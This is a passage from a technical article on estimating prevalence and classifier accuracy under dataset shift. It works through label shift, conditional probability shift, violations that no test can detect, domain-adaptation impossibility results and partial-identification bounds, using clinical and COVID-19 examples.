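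Even selecting patients by their score alone can violate the assumption. Suppose a clinic sends everyone with a medium score elsewhere, which leaves 70% of its diseased patients and 80% of its healthy ones. Each remaining score's share then rises by a factor of 1.43 among the diseased and 1.25 among the healthy, so there is no common h.

A slightly weaker assumption would cover this clinic. Factorizable joint shift gives each class its own constant:

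q(x | y) = c(y) h(x) p(x | y).

Factorizable joint shift includes label shift and covariate shift as special cases, but it does not determine the priors. With two classes, Tasche shows that any prevalence between 0 and 1 fits if the ratio of the two constants is free. For target B, a ratio of 0.63 (diseased to healthy) gives covariate shift and a prevalence of 0.28. A ratio of 1 gives general conditional shift and a prevalence of 0.43, and a ratio of 1.9 gives 0.61. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) also concludes that target labels or further assumptions are necessary. General conditional shift gives a unique prevalence because it assumes a ratio of 1, and unlabeled data cannot confirm that assumption.

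Lang and Liu tested their method on simulated data with 400 target cases and 100 to 600 source cases. In one of three scenarios, label shift was false but their assumption held, and their classifier made fewer errors than four competitors, two of which had access to target labels. This is weaker support for the new assumption than it seems, because the two competitors without target labels estimated the priors by maximum likelihood or a close variant, which is also valid under general conditional shift. The advantage must therefore come largely from how well each method estimated the old label probabilities. Lang and Liu used a neural network for this, while the competitors used simpler methods based on nearby cases.

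### Conditional probability shift

A population may also change in a way that leaves the classes stable within each age group, sex or hospital. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, write z for such a feature and x for the rest of the input. Their conditional probability shift model assumes that

q(x | y, z) = p(x | y, z), while q(y | z) may differ from p(y | z).

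In other words, label shift holds separately in each group, and each group's share of the population may change too. A closely related assumption, sparse joint shift, also covers the case where only the group shares change.

This assumption can explain target B. Suppose half of each source class was young and half was old, with the following scores.

| Source group | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
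| Young | (0.15, 0.10, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) |
| Old | (0.05, 0.50, 0.45) | (0.65, 0.30, 0.05) |
| Both together | (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) |

If all the patients in target B are young, a prevalence of 0.42 reproduces its scores exactly. Medium scores would then be rare because the older patients, who had most of them, are gone. The user can see the patients' ages without labels, so part of this explanation is easy to check.

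Tasche describes how to estimate prevalence under this kind of assumption. The user solves the confusion-matrix identity separately in each group, then averages the results, weighted by the target's group shares. This works if the matrix is invertible in every group. Comparing the grouped and ungrouped estimates provides another check on label shift. If label shift holds for the whole input, including age, the two must agree apart from sampling error.

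Teisseyre and Mielniczuk instead model q(y | z) with logistic regression, which also works when z is a continuous variable such as exact age. They fit the model with an expectation-maximization algorithm that alternates between two steps:

1. For each target case, multiply the old probability of each class, p(y | x, z), by q(y | z) / p(y | z) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
2. Refit the model of q(y | z), using these probabilities in place of the missing labels.

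They tested the method on records of 33,166 intensive-care patients. In the source samples, patients under and over 60 had the same disease rate, while in the target samples the older group had a higher rate. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The results below are for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, with logistic regression as the classifier, a source rate of 10%, and an increase of 70 percentage points among the older patients.

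| Method | Assumption | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | No shift | 0.52 |
| Matrix inversion | Label shift | 0.62 |
| Maximum likelihood | Label shift | 0.64 |
| SEES, an earlier method | Sparse joint shift | 0.77 |
| Teisseyre and Mielniczuk | Conditional probability shift | 0.84 |

However, SEES usually did better when the source rate was 20%, and usually slightly better when a neural network replaced logistic regression. The researchers also created the shift by sampling patients according to disease and age, which guaranteed that symptoms stayed stable within each group.

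Unlike general conditional shift, this assumption has testable consequences. With M score values and K classes, each group has M − K testable equalities if its class distributions are linearly independent. In the example, the young patients pass because 10% of them have medium scores, as did 10% of each young class in the source. Within each group, though, the test still misses the same kinds of violation as before, which the next section covers in general. Splitting the data also leaves fewer labeled cases per group. If 200 diseased source patients are split into ten groups, each group has 20 on average.

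Choosing z is harder. A user who tries age, sex, scanner and hospital in turn may eventually find a grouping that passes by chance. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave open how to find a suitable z from data and how well their method tolerates small violations.

Conditional stability of the classes and covariate shift give the same answer in one case, when the distribution of inputs within each group is the same in the source and target and the inputs distinguish the classes in every group. Then only the mix of groups has changed, and the disease rate in each group is the same as before.

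### Identifying the type of shift in medical images

Roschewitz and colleagues built a procedure designed to identify the type of shift from unlabeled images. It classifies the shift as prevalence shift, covariate shift or a mixture of the two. In practice, "covariate shift" here means any change in image characteristics, such as one caused by a new mix of scanners or patients.

The procedure combines two kinds of evidence, the classifier's outputs and features from a self-supervised encoder, a neural network that learns to describe images without using any labels:

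1. Compare both the outputs and the features between the reference data and the target. If neither differs significantly, report no shift.
2. Otherwise, estimate the target prevalence from the outputs, assuming label shift, and resample the labeled reference images to match it.
3. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ significantly, report prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed before resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift. In all other cases, report covariate shift.

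The researchers tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created shifts of known types by changing the share of diseased patients, women, scanners or data sources in the target sample, and drew 200 samples for each setting. The reference sets contained 1,000 or 2,000 images, except for mammograms, where they contained 1,000 exams of four images each.

| Shift | Target size | Correctly identified |
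|---|---|---|
| Scanner or data source | 500 images (250 mammogram exams) | 89% on average |
| Sex balance and prevalence, two X-ray datasets | 1,000 images | 97% and 75% |
| Scanner and prevalence, X-rays | 1,000 images | 77% |
| Scanner and prevalence, mammograms | 1,000 images | 79% |
| Data source and prevalence, retinal photographs | 1,000 images | 100% |

How well feature-based tests detected changes depended heavily on the encoder. When the share of women in one X-ray dataset fell from 44% to 25%, tests using encoders trained with labels missed the change even with large samples. Tests using self-supervised encoders detected all the changes in sex balance with 1,000 images. This dependence on the encoder may help explain why an earlier benchmark on retinal images, which Roschewitz and colleagues cite, found feature-based tests less accurate than tests on outputs. On mammograms, the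 output test raised somewhat more false alarms than intended.

These are good results for changes in the mix of familiar patients and equipment. The experiments did not include a new disease or a change in how an existing disease looks. The procedure has no category for either, so it would have to classify either one as one of its three types. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure cannot distinguish a change of scanners from a change of patients.

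The procedure can also fail with unlimited data, because step 2 assumes label shift when it estimates the prevalence. Suppose the classifier outputs only two probabilities, one for positive calls and one for negative calls. In the first section's scanner example, the prevalence stayed at 0.20, but a higher false positive rate pushed the estimate to 0.40. The procedure makes the same error, so the outputs match after resampling. The features still differ because the scanner is new, so the procedure reports a mixed shift even though the prevalence never changed.

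The milder variant produces the opposite error. Its positive rate is still 0.20, so the procedure detects no change in the outputs. If the features reveal the milder disease, the procedure reports only covariate shift, even though the prevalence has doubled. If they don't, it reports no shift.

Small samples also bias the procedure toward concluding that only the prevalence has changed. Step 3 takes the lack of a significant difference as evidence for this, but a test with little power will often find no difference even when the images have changed too. A user who then applies a label-shift correction would be relying on an assumption that the test had too little power to reject.

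## Which violations can no test on unlabeled inputs detect?

Target A passes every test described so far because its scores are an exact mixture of the old diseased and healthy scores. Label shift is one of infinitely many possible explanations for this, and no amount of unlabeled data can rule out any of the others.

### One set of inputs, many possible labels

A labeled population has two parts: how often each input occurs, q(x), and how likely each class is for a given input, q(y | x). Unlabeled data reveal only q(x). So take any target input distribution q(x) and, for each input, choose any class probabilities r(y | x) that are nonnegative and sum to one. The product

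q(x, y) = q(x) r(y | x)

is a valid population, and its unlabeled cases have exactly the distribution q(x) whatever r is. The argument that covariate shift always fits was one instance of this, with the old label probabilities as r.

If the mixture condition holds and the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, exactly one choice of r is label shift. To see why, suppose some r satisfies label shift. Its priors then satisfy the mixture condition. Linear independence allows only one such set of priors, π, and Bayes' rule gives

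r(y | x) = π(y) p(x | y) / q(x).

Every other r that changes the label probabilities of inputs that actually occur must change at least one class-conditional distribution.

For target A, label shift gives disease probabilities of 0.09, 0.50 and 0.80 at low, medium and high scores. We can replace these with any other three numbers between 0 and 1 without changing how often each score occurs, so the possible assignments form a cube in which the label-shift probabilities are one point.

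Every choice of r produces the same data, so any test rejects with the same probability for all of them. If a test rejects at most 5% of the time when label shift holds, it also rejects at most 5% of the time when label shift fails in one of these ways. This applies to domain classifiers, tests on image features and comparisons between several models, because they all use the same data.

### Violations that fit target A

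Each row below reproduces target A's proportions of (0.46, 0.24, 0.30), apart from rounding. In each case, label-shift methods estimate a prevalence of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.78.

| What happened | True prevalence | Diseased scores | Healthy scores | Accuracy | Diseased share of positive calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.40 | (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
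| New definition of the disease | 0.46 | (0.09, 0.39, 0.52) | (0.78, 0.11, 0.11) | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| A fifth of the diseased look healthy | 0.50 | (0.22, 0.28, 0.50) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Drifts in both classes cancel | 0.40 | (0.25, 0.30, 0.45) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| The classes become indistinguishable | 0.40 | (0.46, 0.24, 0.30) | (0.46, 0.24, 0.30) | 0.54 | 0.40 |

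**The labels change while the inputs stay fixed.** Suppose a new guideline counts half of the previously healthy patients with medium scores as diseased. The patients and their images are the same, so no test on inputs can detect the change. The estimate of 0.40 is still correct under the old definition, but 46% of patients have the disease under the new one. Such a change can be arbitrarily large. If a database update swapped the codes for "diseased" and "healthy", the classifier's measured accuracy would fall to 0.22 without any change in the unlabeled data.

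**One class drifts toward another.** Suppose a fifth of the diseased patients now have such early or mild disease that their scores are distributed like those of healthy patients. The new diseased distribution is then

0.8 × (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) + 0.2 × (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) = (0.22, 0.28, 0.50).

At a true prevalence of 0.50, this gives target A. The methods count the diseased patients who look healthy as healthy, so they estimate the prevalence at 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40. In general, if a share *a* of diseased patients look healthy, the estimate is the true prevalence multiplied by 1 − *a*.

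The same numbers can also result from errors in the target labels. If a laxer laboratory test supplies those labels, a fifth of the patients recorded as diseased may be healthy. In that case, the recorded prevalence is 0.50 but the true prevalence is 0.40. Unlabeled data cannot show whether an estimate of 0.40 misses a fifth of the sick patients or correctly excludes the laboratory's false positives. Even the recorded labels would not settle this without a better reference test.

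**Drifts in different classes can cancel.** Suppose the share of high scores falls by 0.15 among the diseased and rises by 0.10 among the healthy, with opposite changes of the same size in the share of low scores. At a prevalence of 0.40 these changes cancel in the overall score distribution, since 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.60 × 0.10. The prevalence estimate is still correct, but sensitivity has fallen from 0.60 to 0.45 and the false positive rate has doubled to 0.20. Only 60% of the positive calls are now correct, rather than the 80% the user expects.

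For every mixture of the old class distributions, the low share plus six times the medium share is 1.90. Here it is 2.05 among the diseased and 1.80 among the healthy, so neither of these class distributions is such a mixture. With labels, the user could see both changes, but in the unlabeled data the two groups together average 1.90.

**The classes become indistinguishable.** At one point in the power study of Vaz and colleagues, the negative class came to match the positive one, and the mixture condition still held. If this happened in the running example, both classes would have scores of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and the estimated prevalence would be 1 even if only a tenth of the patients were diseased.

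The version that fits target A gives both classes the same score distribution, (0.46, 0.24, 0.30), so the score carries no information about the disease. Patients with positive calls are no more likely to be ill than patients with negative calls, and any true prevalence from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. The last row of the table uses 0.40 only for comparison.

**A new class can look like a mix of old ones.** Suppose 30% of patients have the old disease, 50% are healthy, and 20% have a new condition with scores of (0.40, 0.25, 0.35). The total is again target A, because the new condition's scores lie halfway between those of the diseased and the healthy. The estimate for the old disease is therefore 40% instead of the true 30%.

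*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) studies this problem assuming that the old classes have kept their distributions. If every class occurs in the target, users can determine the class shares only if there is some set of inputs that the new class never produces and on which the old classes are still linearly independent. For instance, if the new condition never causes low or medium scores, the user can calculate how many patients belong to the old classes from the shares of those two scores. In target A, the old classes would account for everyone, so the user could rule out a new condition. But the user must know in advance which scores the new condition never causes.

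**The inputs change but the summary doesn't.** This is the only kind of violation here that a better test can detect. Suppose medium scores come from images with either a sharp or a blurred shadow. In the source, 20% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy ones had a medium score with a sharp shadow. Under label shift, the share of all target patients with this combination must lie between 5% and 20%. If it is only 4% in target A, a test on the score alone still passes, but a test that also uses the shadow type can reject label shift, given enough data.

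The richer test shows that something has changed, but not whether the change affects the estimate. A new scanner may have blurred the images without affecting the scores, in which case the estimate of 0.40 is still correct. Or the blur may have come with one of the other drifts in the table. Some violations remain undetectable however rich the summary is, because the argument about r applies to raw images as well as to scores.

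### Visible and hidden drift

Most real drift is neither fully visible nor fully hidden. To separate the two parts, start with the net drift, which is the average change within the classes, weighted by the true target priors:

δ(x) = Σ q(y) [q(x | y) − p(x | y)], summed over the classes y.

The target distribution is then

q(x) = Σ q(y) p(x | y) + δ(x).

The user would see this sum if the classes had kept their old distributions, so only δ can make the mixture condition fail.

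In the running example, raising the prevalence by an amount a changes the score proportions by a × (−0.6, +0.1, +0.5). Any part of the net drift with this form looks exactly like a change in prevalence, so we can write

δ = a × (−0.6, +0.1, +0.5) + residual.

The estimated prevalence is the true prevalence plus *a*, and a test can detect only the residual. The table divides the drift using the estimate from positive calls. The last column shows how far the low share plus six times the medium share is from 1.90.

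| Drift | True prevalence | Net drift | Error in prevalence, a | Visible deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the diseased look healthy | 0.50 | (+0.06, −0.01, −0.05) | −0.10 | 0 |
| Drifts in both classes cancel | 0.40 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Milder variant | 0.40 | (+0.08, +0.02, −0.10) | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| A few healthy patients move from medium to low | 0.40 | (+0.01, −0.01, 0) | 0 | −0.05 |

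The visible deviation is the same whichever method is used to fit the prevalence. The value of a can differ between methods because they divide a visible drift differently, but they all give the same value when the drift lies entirely along the line between the old classes.

A drift along this line can become detectable if it is large enough to push the total past one end, because the fitted prevalence would then be below 0 or above 1. If the drift is smaller than that, more data only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

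With M possible values and K linearly independent classes, the class distributions can change in K(M − 1) independent ways. As before, M − K of these are visible. Another K − 1 become errors in the priors, and the remaining (K − 1)(M − 1) cancel between the classes.

| Summary | Total | Visible | Error in the priors | Cancel between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high score, two classes | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
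| Score in ten bins, two classes | 18 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Hard prediction, ten classes | 90 | 0 | 9 | 81 |
| The same, split into confident and doubtful | 190 | 10 | 9 | 171 |

These counts are not probabilities. Real changes may favor some directions over others, which matters for how often hidden drift occurs in practice.

### When is the accuracy identifiable?

Users may care less about label shift itself than about whether the classifier still works. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) suppose that the user knows the labeled source distribution and the unlabeled target distribution exactly, so there is no sampling error. They prove that the user can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target if and only if the available assumptions leave just one possible q(y | x).

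If only one set of label probabilities is possible, the user can calculate how often any classifier is wrong at each input, then average over the target inputs to get its error rate.

For the other direction, suppose two different sets of disease probabilities, r and r′, both fit. We can build a classifier whose accuracy differs between them:

1. Where r gives a higher disease probability than r′, the classifier predicts "healthy".
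2. Where r gives a lower disease probability than r′, it predicts "diseased".
3. Where the two agree, its prediction doesn't matter.

Wherever r and r′ differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under r. Its total error is therefore higher under r, even though the observable data are identical. Any method using only these data gives the same answer in both cases, so its answer must be wrong in at least one.

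For example, suppose a fifth of diseased patients look healthy. Disease is then more likely at every score than it is under label shift, so the construction gives a classifier that calls everyone diseased. This classifier's accuracy is 0.40 under label shift and 0.50 if a fifth of diseased patients look healthy, and we cannot tell from target A's scores which accuracy is correct.

So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions that fit both covariate shift and label shift. Their claim that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier is slightly too strong. One term in the published proof has the wrong sign, and with the sign corrected, the two errors are equal for some classifiers. The sign error also matters in the running example, because the printed formula doesn't depend on the distributions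 being normal. It would make the error in target A higher under covariate shift than under label shift, but the error is actually lower (0.20 versus 0.22). The main theorem is unaffected, because it concerns arbitrary classifiers. A user may still be able to determine the accuracy of one particular classifier without knowing all the label probabilities.

The same paper proposes a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It picks a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on the source. The share of target cases below that threshold is the predicted error rate on the target. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods in tests on image and text datasets. The estimates were still far off when the target contained new subpopulations, and Garg and colleagues point out that the method, like every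 other, must fail for some shifts.

For target A, this method predicts an accuracy of 0.76 if it breaks ties at random. A simpler method, which averages the classifier's confidence, gives 0.80 when the classifier is calibrated on the source. The label-shift calculation gives 0.78. The agreement between the three methods could falsely reassure a user, because the true accuracy could be 0.72, 0.70, 0.66 or 0.54, as in the table of violations.

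### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Earlier research reached similar conclusions about training classifiers. Domain adaptation is the problem of building a classifier for a target population from labeled source data and unlabeled target data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that seem as if they should make this possible:

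- Covariate shift holds.
- The source and target inputs are similar, in the sense that any region where two candidate classifiers disagree has nearly the same probability in both.
- Some candidate classifier has a low error in both populations.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports proofs that covariate shift combined with either one of the other two assumptions is not enough to guarantee low error on the target. For any learning method and any sample sizes, some labeling of the target satisfies both assumptions but gives the method an error of at least one half, with probability at least one half. The survey adds that covariate shift is redundant when the other two assumptions hold.

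One half is a natural limit. If two opposite labelings of the target both satisfy the assumptions, any classifier's error rates under the two add up to 1. Its error rate is therefore at least one half under at least one of them, and the unlabeled data can't show which labeling is correct.

One of their examples shows how little covariate shift can guarantee. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each candidate classifier splits them at a threshold. The source inputs are the odd multiples of some small step, and all belong to class 0. The target inputs are the even multiples, and all belong to class 1. The two sets interleave, so any threshold splits them in nearly the same proportions. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both sets, so none has conflicting labels. But a classifier that fits the source perfectly is wrong on almost the entire target.

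Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting the source to resemble the target can be harmful. They describe pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data, where reweighting greatly improves the classifier for one task and makes it much worse for the other.

These theorems do not rule out success under label shift. When the classes are linearly independent, label shift leaves only one possible set of label probabilities, and the estimates approach it as the samples grow. The theorems about covariate shift partly concern a different difficulty, limited sample size. When the source and target cover the same inputs, covariate shift also leaves only one possible q(y | x), but a user may never see the same input twice. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that the total sample size needed can increase without limit as the number of possible inputs grows,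 even under very strong assumptions. They also describe settings where most of that sample can be unlabeled target data, so such data can be useful when the assumptions hold.

Some methods train a neural network to produce features with the same overall distribution in the source and the target, while keeping its source error low. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues construct a counterexample in which both goals are met but the classifier still fails on the target, because the class-conditional distributions have changed.

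Sparse joint shift, which allows only the labels and a few features to change, is a weaker assumption than label shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that it can still be enough to identify the target distribution if a linear independence condition holds. If all the features may change, the assumption excludes nothing, and the target distribution can't be identified.

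An assumption may also reduce the possibilities to two without deciding between them. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume that some feature allows accurate classification in both populations, but the user doesn't know which. Suppose every diseased source patient has both a fever and a rash, and every healthy one has neither. A rule based on fever and a rule based on rash are both perfect on the source. If every target patient has exactly one of the two symptoms, the rules disagree about everyone. Unlabeled data cannot settle which rule is right, though a few labels could. (The mixture condition would fail here, because no source patient had only one symptom. The failure would rule out label shift but would not help to choose a rule.)

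### Are undetectable violations contrived?

One could object that a violation can be exactly invisible only by coincidence. In the running example, the possible score distributions fill a triangle, and the mixtures form only a line segment inside it. A drift in a random direction has zero probability of landing exactly on that segment. The more levels the score has, the more equalities the target distribution must satisfy to be a mixture.

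The objection is fair for drifts that cancel, because they do so at only one prevalence. If the same two drifted classes occurred at a prevalence of 0.30, the low share plus six times the medium share would be 1.875, slightly below 1.90. A test would need about 67,000 target cases to detect this difference 80% of the time, even if the source were known exactly.

But some real changes keep the data on the segment without any coincidence. Redefining the disease is one example, because it doesn't change any inputs. Another is a screening program that starts finding some patients before the disease affects their scans, when those scans are indistinguishable from healthy people's. The new diseased distribution is then a mixture of the old diseased and healthy distributions, for raw images as well as for scores. The total is still a mixture of those two distributions at every prevalence, so neither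 more score levels nor more months of data will reveal the change.

COVID-19 may have come close to this. In the CT study described in the first section, lung lesions were only 60% as common among patients with Omicron as among those with earlier variants. If scans without lesions look like those of uninfected people, and lesions look the same in both groups of patients, the distribution of Omicron scans is a mixture of 60% the earlier-variant distribution and 40% the uninfected one. A classifier validated on the earlier patients would then give a prevalence estimate 60% as large as the true value, and no test on unlabeled scans could reveal the error. The second assumption isn't quite true, because the pneumonia also changed in extent and appearance. A test could look for that difference, but it may be small.

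A drift that is slightly visible can also go unnoticed. Suppose the healthy-looking fifth of the diseased in target A have score proportions of (0.65, 0.25, 0.10), instead of the (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) of healthy patients. At a true prevalence of 0.50, the target proportions become (0.455, 0.245, 0.30). The prevalence estimate from positive calls is still 0.40, and the visible deviation is only 0.025. With 1,000 target cases and the source known exactly, the chi-square test would reject about 6% of the time, barely more than its 5% false alarm rate. Detecting the violation 80% of the time would take about 69,000 target cases.

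In practice, even that many may not be enough, because the source distributions are uncertain too. With 1,000 labeled source cases, 200 of them diseased, sampling error in the source alone gives the measured deviation a standard error of about 0.09, more than three times the deviation itself. Collecting more unlabeled target data does not reduce this error.

Unlabeled data cannot show how often such drifts occur. Records of what changed at the clinic are often more informative than another test on the scores. A new diagnostic guideline, a new screening program or a switch to a different laboratory test is a reason to suspect hidden drift, even when the scores fit the mixture condition perfectly.

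## How tightly can prevalence be bounded when the classes may drift?

Hidden drift can make any single prevalence estimate wrong, but users who can limit how far the classes may have drifted can still calculate a range. Econometricians call this partial identification. Analysts make only the assumptions they can defend, rather than adding more until a single value fits the data. They then report every value that still fits, which is called the identified set. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls an identified set sharp if it is the smallest one the data and assumptions allow. A wider set is still valid but includes values the analyst could have ruled out.

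With no limit on drift, every prevalence p from 0 to 1 fits any target data, because both classes could now have the target distribution q(x):

p q(x) + (1 − p) q(x) = q(x).

A narrower range therefore has to come from a limit on drift.

### Limits on sensitivity and the false positive rate

The simplest limit is a range for each error rate. Suppose a clinic believes that sensitivity, which was 0.60 in the source, is now somewhere between 0.50 and 0.70, and that the false positive rate, which was 0.10, is between 0.05 and 0.15. In target A, 30% of the calls are positive. The prevalence formula then gives a lower result when either rate rises, because the positive rate lies between the two. The lowest possible prevalence therefore combines the two highest rates, and the highest possible prevalence combines the two lowest:

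lowest = (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.15) = 0.27
highest = (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.56.

These bounds are sharp. The rates used at each end are permitted and reproduce the positive rate of 0.30, and we can reach every prevalence in between by varying the rates smoothly. The low and medium scores don't narrow the range, because the clinic has limited only the share of high scores in each class. Both classes could split their remaining patients between low and medium in the proportions seen in target A.

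The same assumptions put the classifier's accuracy between 0.70 and 0.85, compared with the single value of 0.78 under label shift.

### Replacing part of each class

A second kind of limit applies to the whole score distribution. Suppose each class keeps at least 80% of its old distribution, and the other 20% can be anything:

q(x | y) = 0.8 p(x | y) + 0.2 g(x | y),

where g is an arbitrary distribution that may differ between classes. This covers the case from the previous section in which a fifth of the diseased look healthy, along with new subgroups, new equipment at some sites and anything else that affects no more than a fifth of a class.

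At every score, the cases that kept their old distribution cannot outnumber the cases that the user observes. With p for the prevalence, target A gives three inequalities:

- low: 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.6p) ≤ 0.46, so p ≥ 0.21
- medium: 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.1p) ≤ 0.24, so p ≤ 1
- high: 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.5p) ≤ 0.30, so p ≤ 0.55.

The prevalence is therefore between 0.21 and 0.55.

This range is sharp if every prevalence in it is possible for some permitted population. At a prevalence of 0.55, the unchanged 80% of cases accounts for (0.296, 0.204, 0.30) of the target. The remainder, (0.164, 0.036, 0), sums to 0.20, so it can serve as the replaced cases. If both classes receive replacements in those proportions, the score distribution becomes (0.244, 0.276, 0.480) for the diseased and (0.724, 0.196, 0.080) for the healthy. Mixing these at a prevalence of 0.55 gives target A. The same construction works at any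 prevalence that satisfies the inequalities.

With K classes, the bounds are the answers to a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Let ε(y) be the largest share of class y that may have been replaced. To bound the share of one class, the user finds the smallest and largest values of its π(y) that satisfy

π(y) ≥ 0 for every class y, Σ π(y) = 1, and
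Σ (1 − ε(y)) π(y) p(x | y) ≤ q(x) for every value x,

with both sums over the classes. The bounds are sharp for the same reason as before: the leftover part of q(x) is never negative, its total is Σ ε(y) π(y), and we can divide it among the classes as replacements.

In the running example with mild disease as a third class, the healthy share of target A is between 0.20 and 0.60 under label shift. If a fifth of every class may have been replaced, that range widens to between 0 and 0.79.

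Ranges for the error rates also fit into a linear program. The difficulty is that the target rate of each predicted class depends on products of two unknowns, a class share and an error rate. The user can avoid this by treating the product as the unknown. Let m(ŷ, y) be the share of all target cases that have true class y and predicted class ŷ. If the rate of prediction ŷ in class y must lie between L and U, the constraints are

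L π(y) ≤ m(ŷ, y) ≤ U π(y),
Σ m(ŷ, y) = π(y), summed over the predictions, and
Σ m(ŷ, y) = q(ŷ), summed over the true classes.

Every solution describes a complete population, so these bounds are sharp too. For target A the program returns 0.27 and 0.56 again.

### Bounds on early COVID-19 prevalence

Partial identification can be informative even with poor data, such as those from the first months of COVID-19. Few people were tested, those who were tested were probably more likely than others to be infected, and the tests missed some infections. In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2021) bounded the prevalence from the share of people tested and the share of tests that were positive.

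He assumed that the tests gave no false positives and had a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95. Dividing the positive rate by the sensitivity then gives the prevalence among tested people. In Italy on April 24, 2020, for instance, about 12% of tests had been positive, so between 12% and 17% of tested people had been infected. That range doesn't cover the untested, who were about 97% of the population and could in principle all have been infected.

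Stoye therefore limited selection by assuming that the odds of getting tested were at least as high for infected people as for uninfected people. Prevalence in the whole population then can't exceed prevalence among the tested. The lower bound is the prevalence if every infected person got tested.

| Place, April 24, 2020 | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound if the odds of testing were at least three times as high for the infected |
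|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.3% | 29.9% | 12.7% |
| New York | 1.5% | 51.9% | 27.4% |
| Italy | 0.3% | 16.9% | 6.6% |

These ranges are wide, but they were narrow enough to test the speculation at the time that COVID-19 was no deadlier than flu. Dividing Italy's deaths by the largest possible number of infections gives an infection fatality rate of at least 0.26%. The lower bound had already passed 0.1% on March 29, which Stoye considers strong evidence against that speculation.

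Stoye's comparison with an earlier analysis by Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari shows that the bounds depend heavily on which quantity the analyst limits. Manski and Molinari assumed that a negative test was correct with a probability between 0.60 and 0.90. This allows up to 40% of people with negative tests to be infected, so the upper bound on prevalence can never fall below 40%. For Illinois on March 16, their method gives an upper bound of 46%, compared with Stoye's 13%. It also implies a sensitivity of only 0.20 to 0.50, which Stoye considers implausible.

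The same problem would arise with a classifier. The probability of disease after a negative prediction depends on the prevalence, so limiting that probability partly assumes the prevalence we want to bound. Limits on sensitivity and the false positive rate don't have this problem. Stoye's bounds also allow sensitivity to vary across places and times, as long as it stays within its range.

### Why sensitivity and specificity belong together

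Even without drift, users may be unsure of a classifier's sensitivity and specificity because the labels used to validate it were imperfect. Obradović studies this problem for diagnostic tests, which researchers usually evaluate by comparing them with a reference test. If the reference test makes mistakes, the comparison measures agreement with the reference rather than accuracy. He assumes that the reference test's sensitivity and specificity are known, at least approximately, but makes no assumption about whether the two tests tend to make the same mistakes.

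His main application is to BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. In the study that its manufacturer submitted to US regulators, 460 people with recent symptoms took both the antigen test and a PCR test.

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| Antigen positive | 99 | 5 |
| Antigen negative | 18 | 338 |

The antigen test detected 99 of the 117 PCR-positive cases, an apparent sensitivity of 84.6%. Obradović assumes that PCR has a sensitivity of 90% and no false positives. In that case, about 130 people were infected, and PCR missed 13 of them. The antigen test detected between zero and five of those 13, so its true sensitivity was between 99/130 (76%) and 104/130 (80%), below the apparent 84.6%.

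Specificity depends on the same five people. The antigen test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 100% if all five were infected, and a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 98.5% if all five were healthy. The higher sensitivity goes with the higher specificity, and the possible pairs form a line segment. Treating the two ranges separately would give a rectangle that includes impossible pairs, such as a sensitivity of 80% with a specificity of 98.5%, which would count the same five people as both infected and healthy.

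These impossible pairs widen the bounds on prevalence. Suppose 10% of people in another population test positive for the antigen, and the test performs there as it did in the study. The pairs on the segment give a prevalence between 11.4% and 12.5%. The rectangle gives 10.8% to 13.1%, about twice the width. If 22.6% tested positive, as in the study, every pair on the segment would give a prevalence of 28.3%, while the rectangle would still give a range.

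Assuming that two tests tend to miss the same infections can narrow the sensitivity range further. When PCR misses an infection, it is often because the swab contains no virus, and an antigen test on a swab from the same place will then probably miss it too. Obradović therefore assumes that when PCR misses an infection, the antigen test is at least as likely to miss it as to find it. In an independent study of 877 people without symptoms, this assumption reduces the upper bound on sensitivity from 71% to 67%, with the lower bound at 62%.

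The running example shows when users can take advantage of the segment. Suppose the clinic doubts its validation labels but knows the source prevalence of 0.20. The source positive rate was also 0.20, so

0.20 × sensitivity + 0.80 × false positive rate = 0.20.

As sensitivity rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the false positive rate must fall from 0.125 to 0.075. If label shift holds, the prevalence in target A is then between 0.36 and 0.47, a much narrower range than the earlier 0.27 to 0.56. But this equation links the two rates only in the source. If they drifted after validation, both could have risen, so the wider bounds apply.

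### How much drift do the data require?

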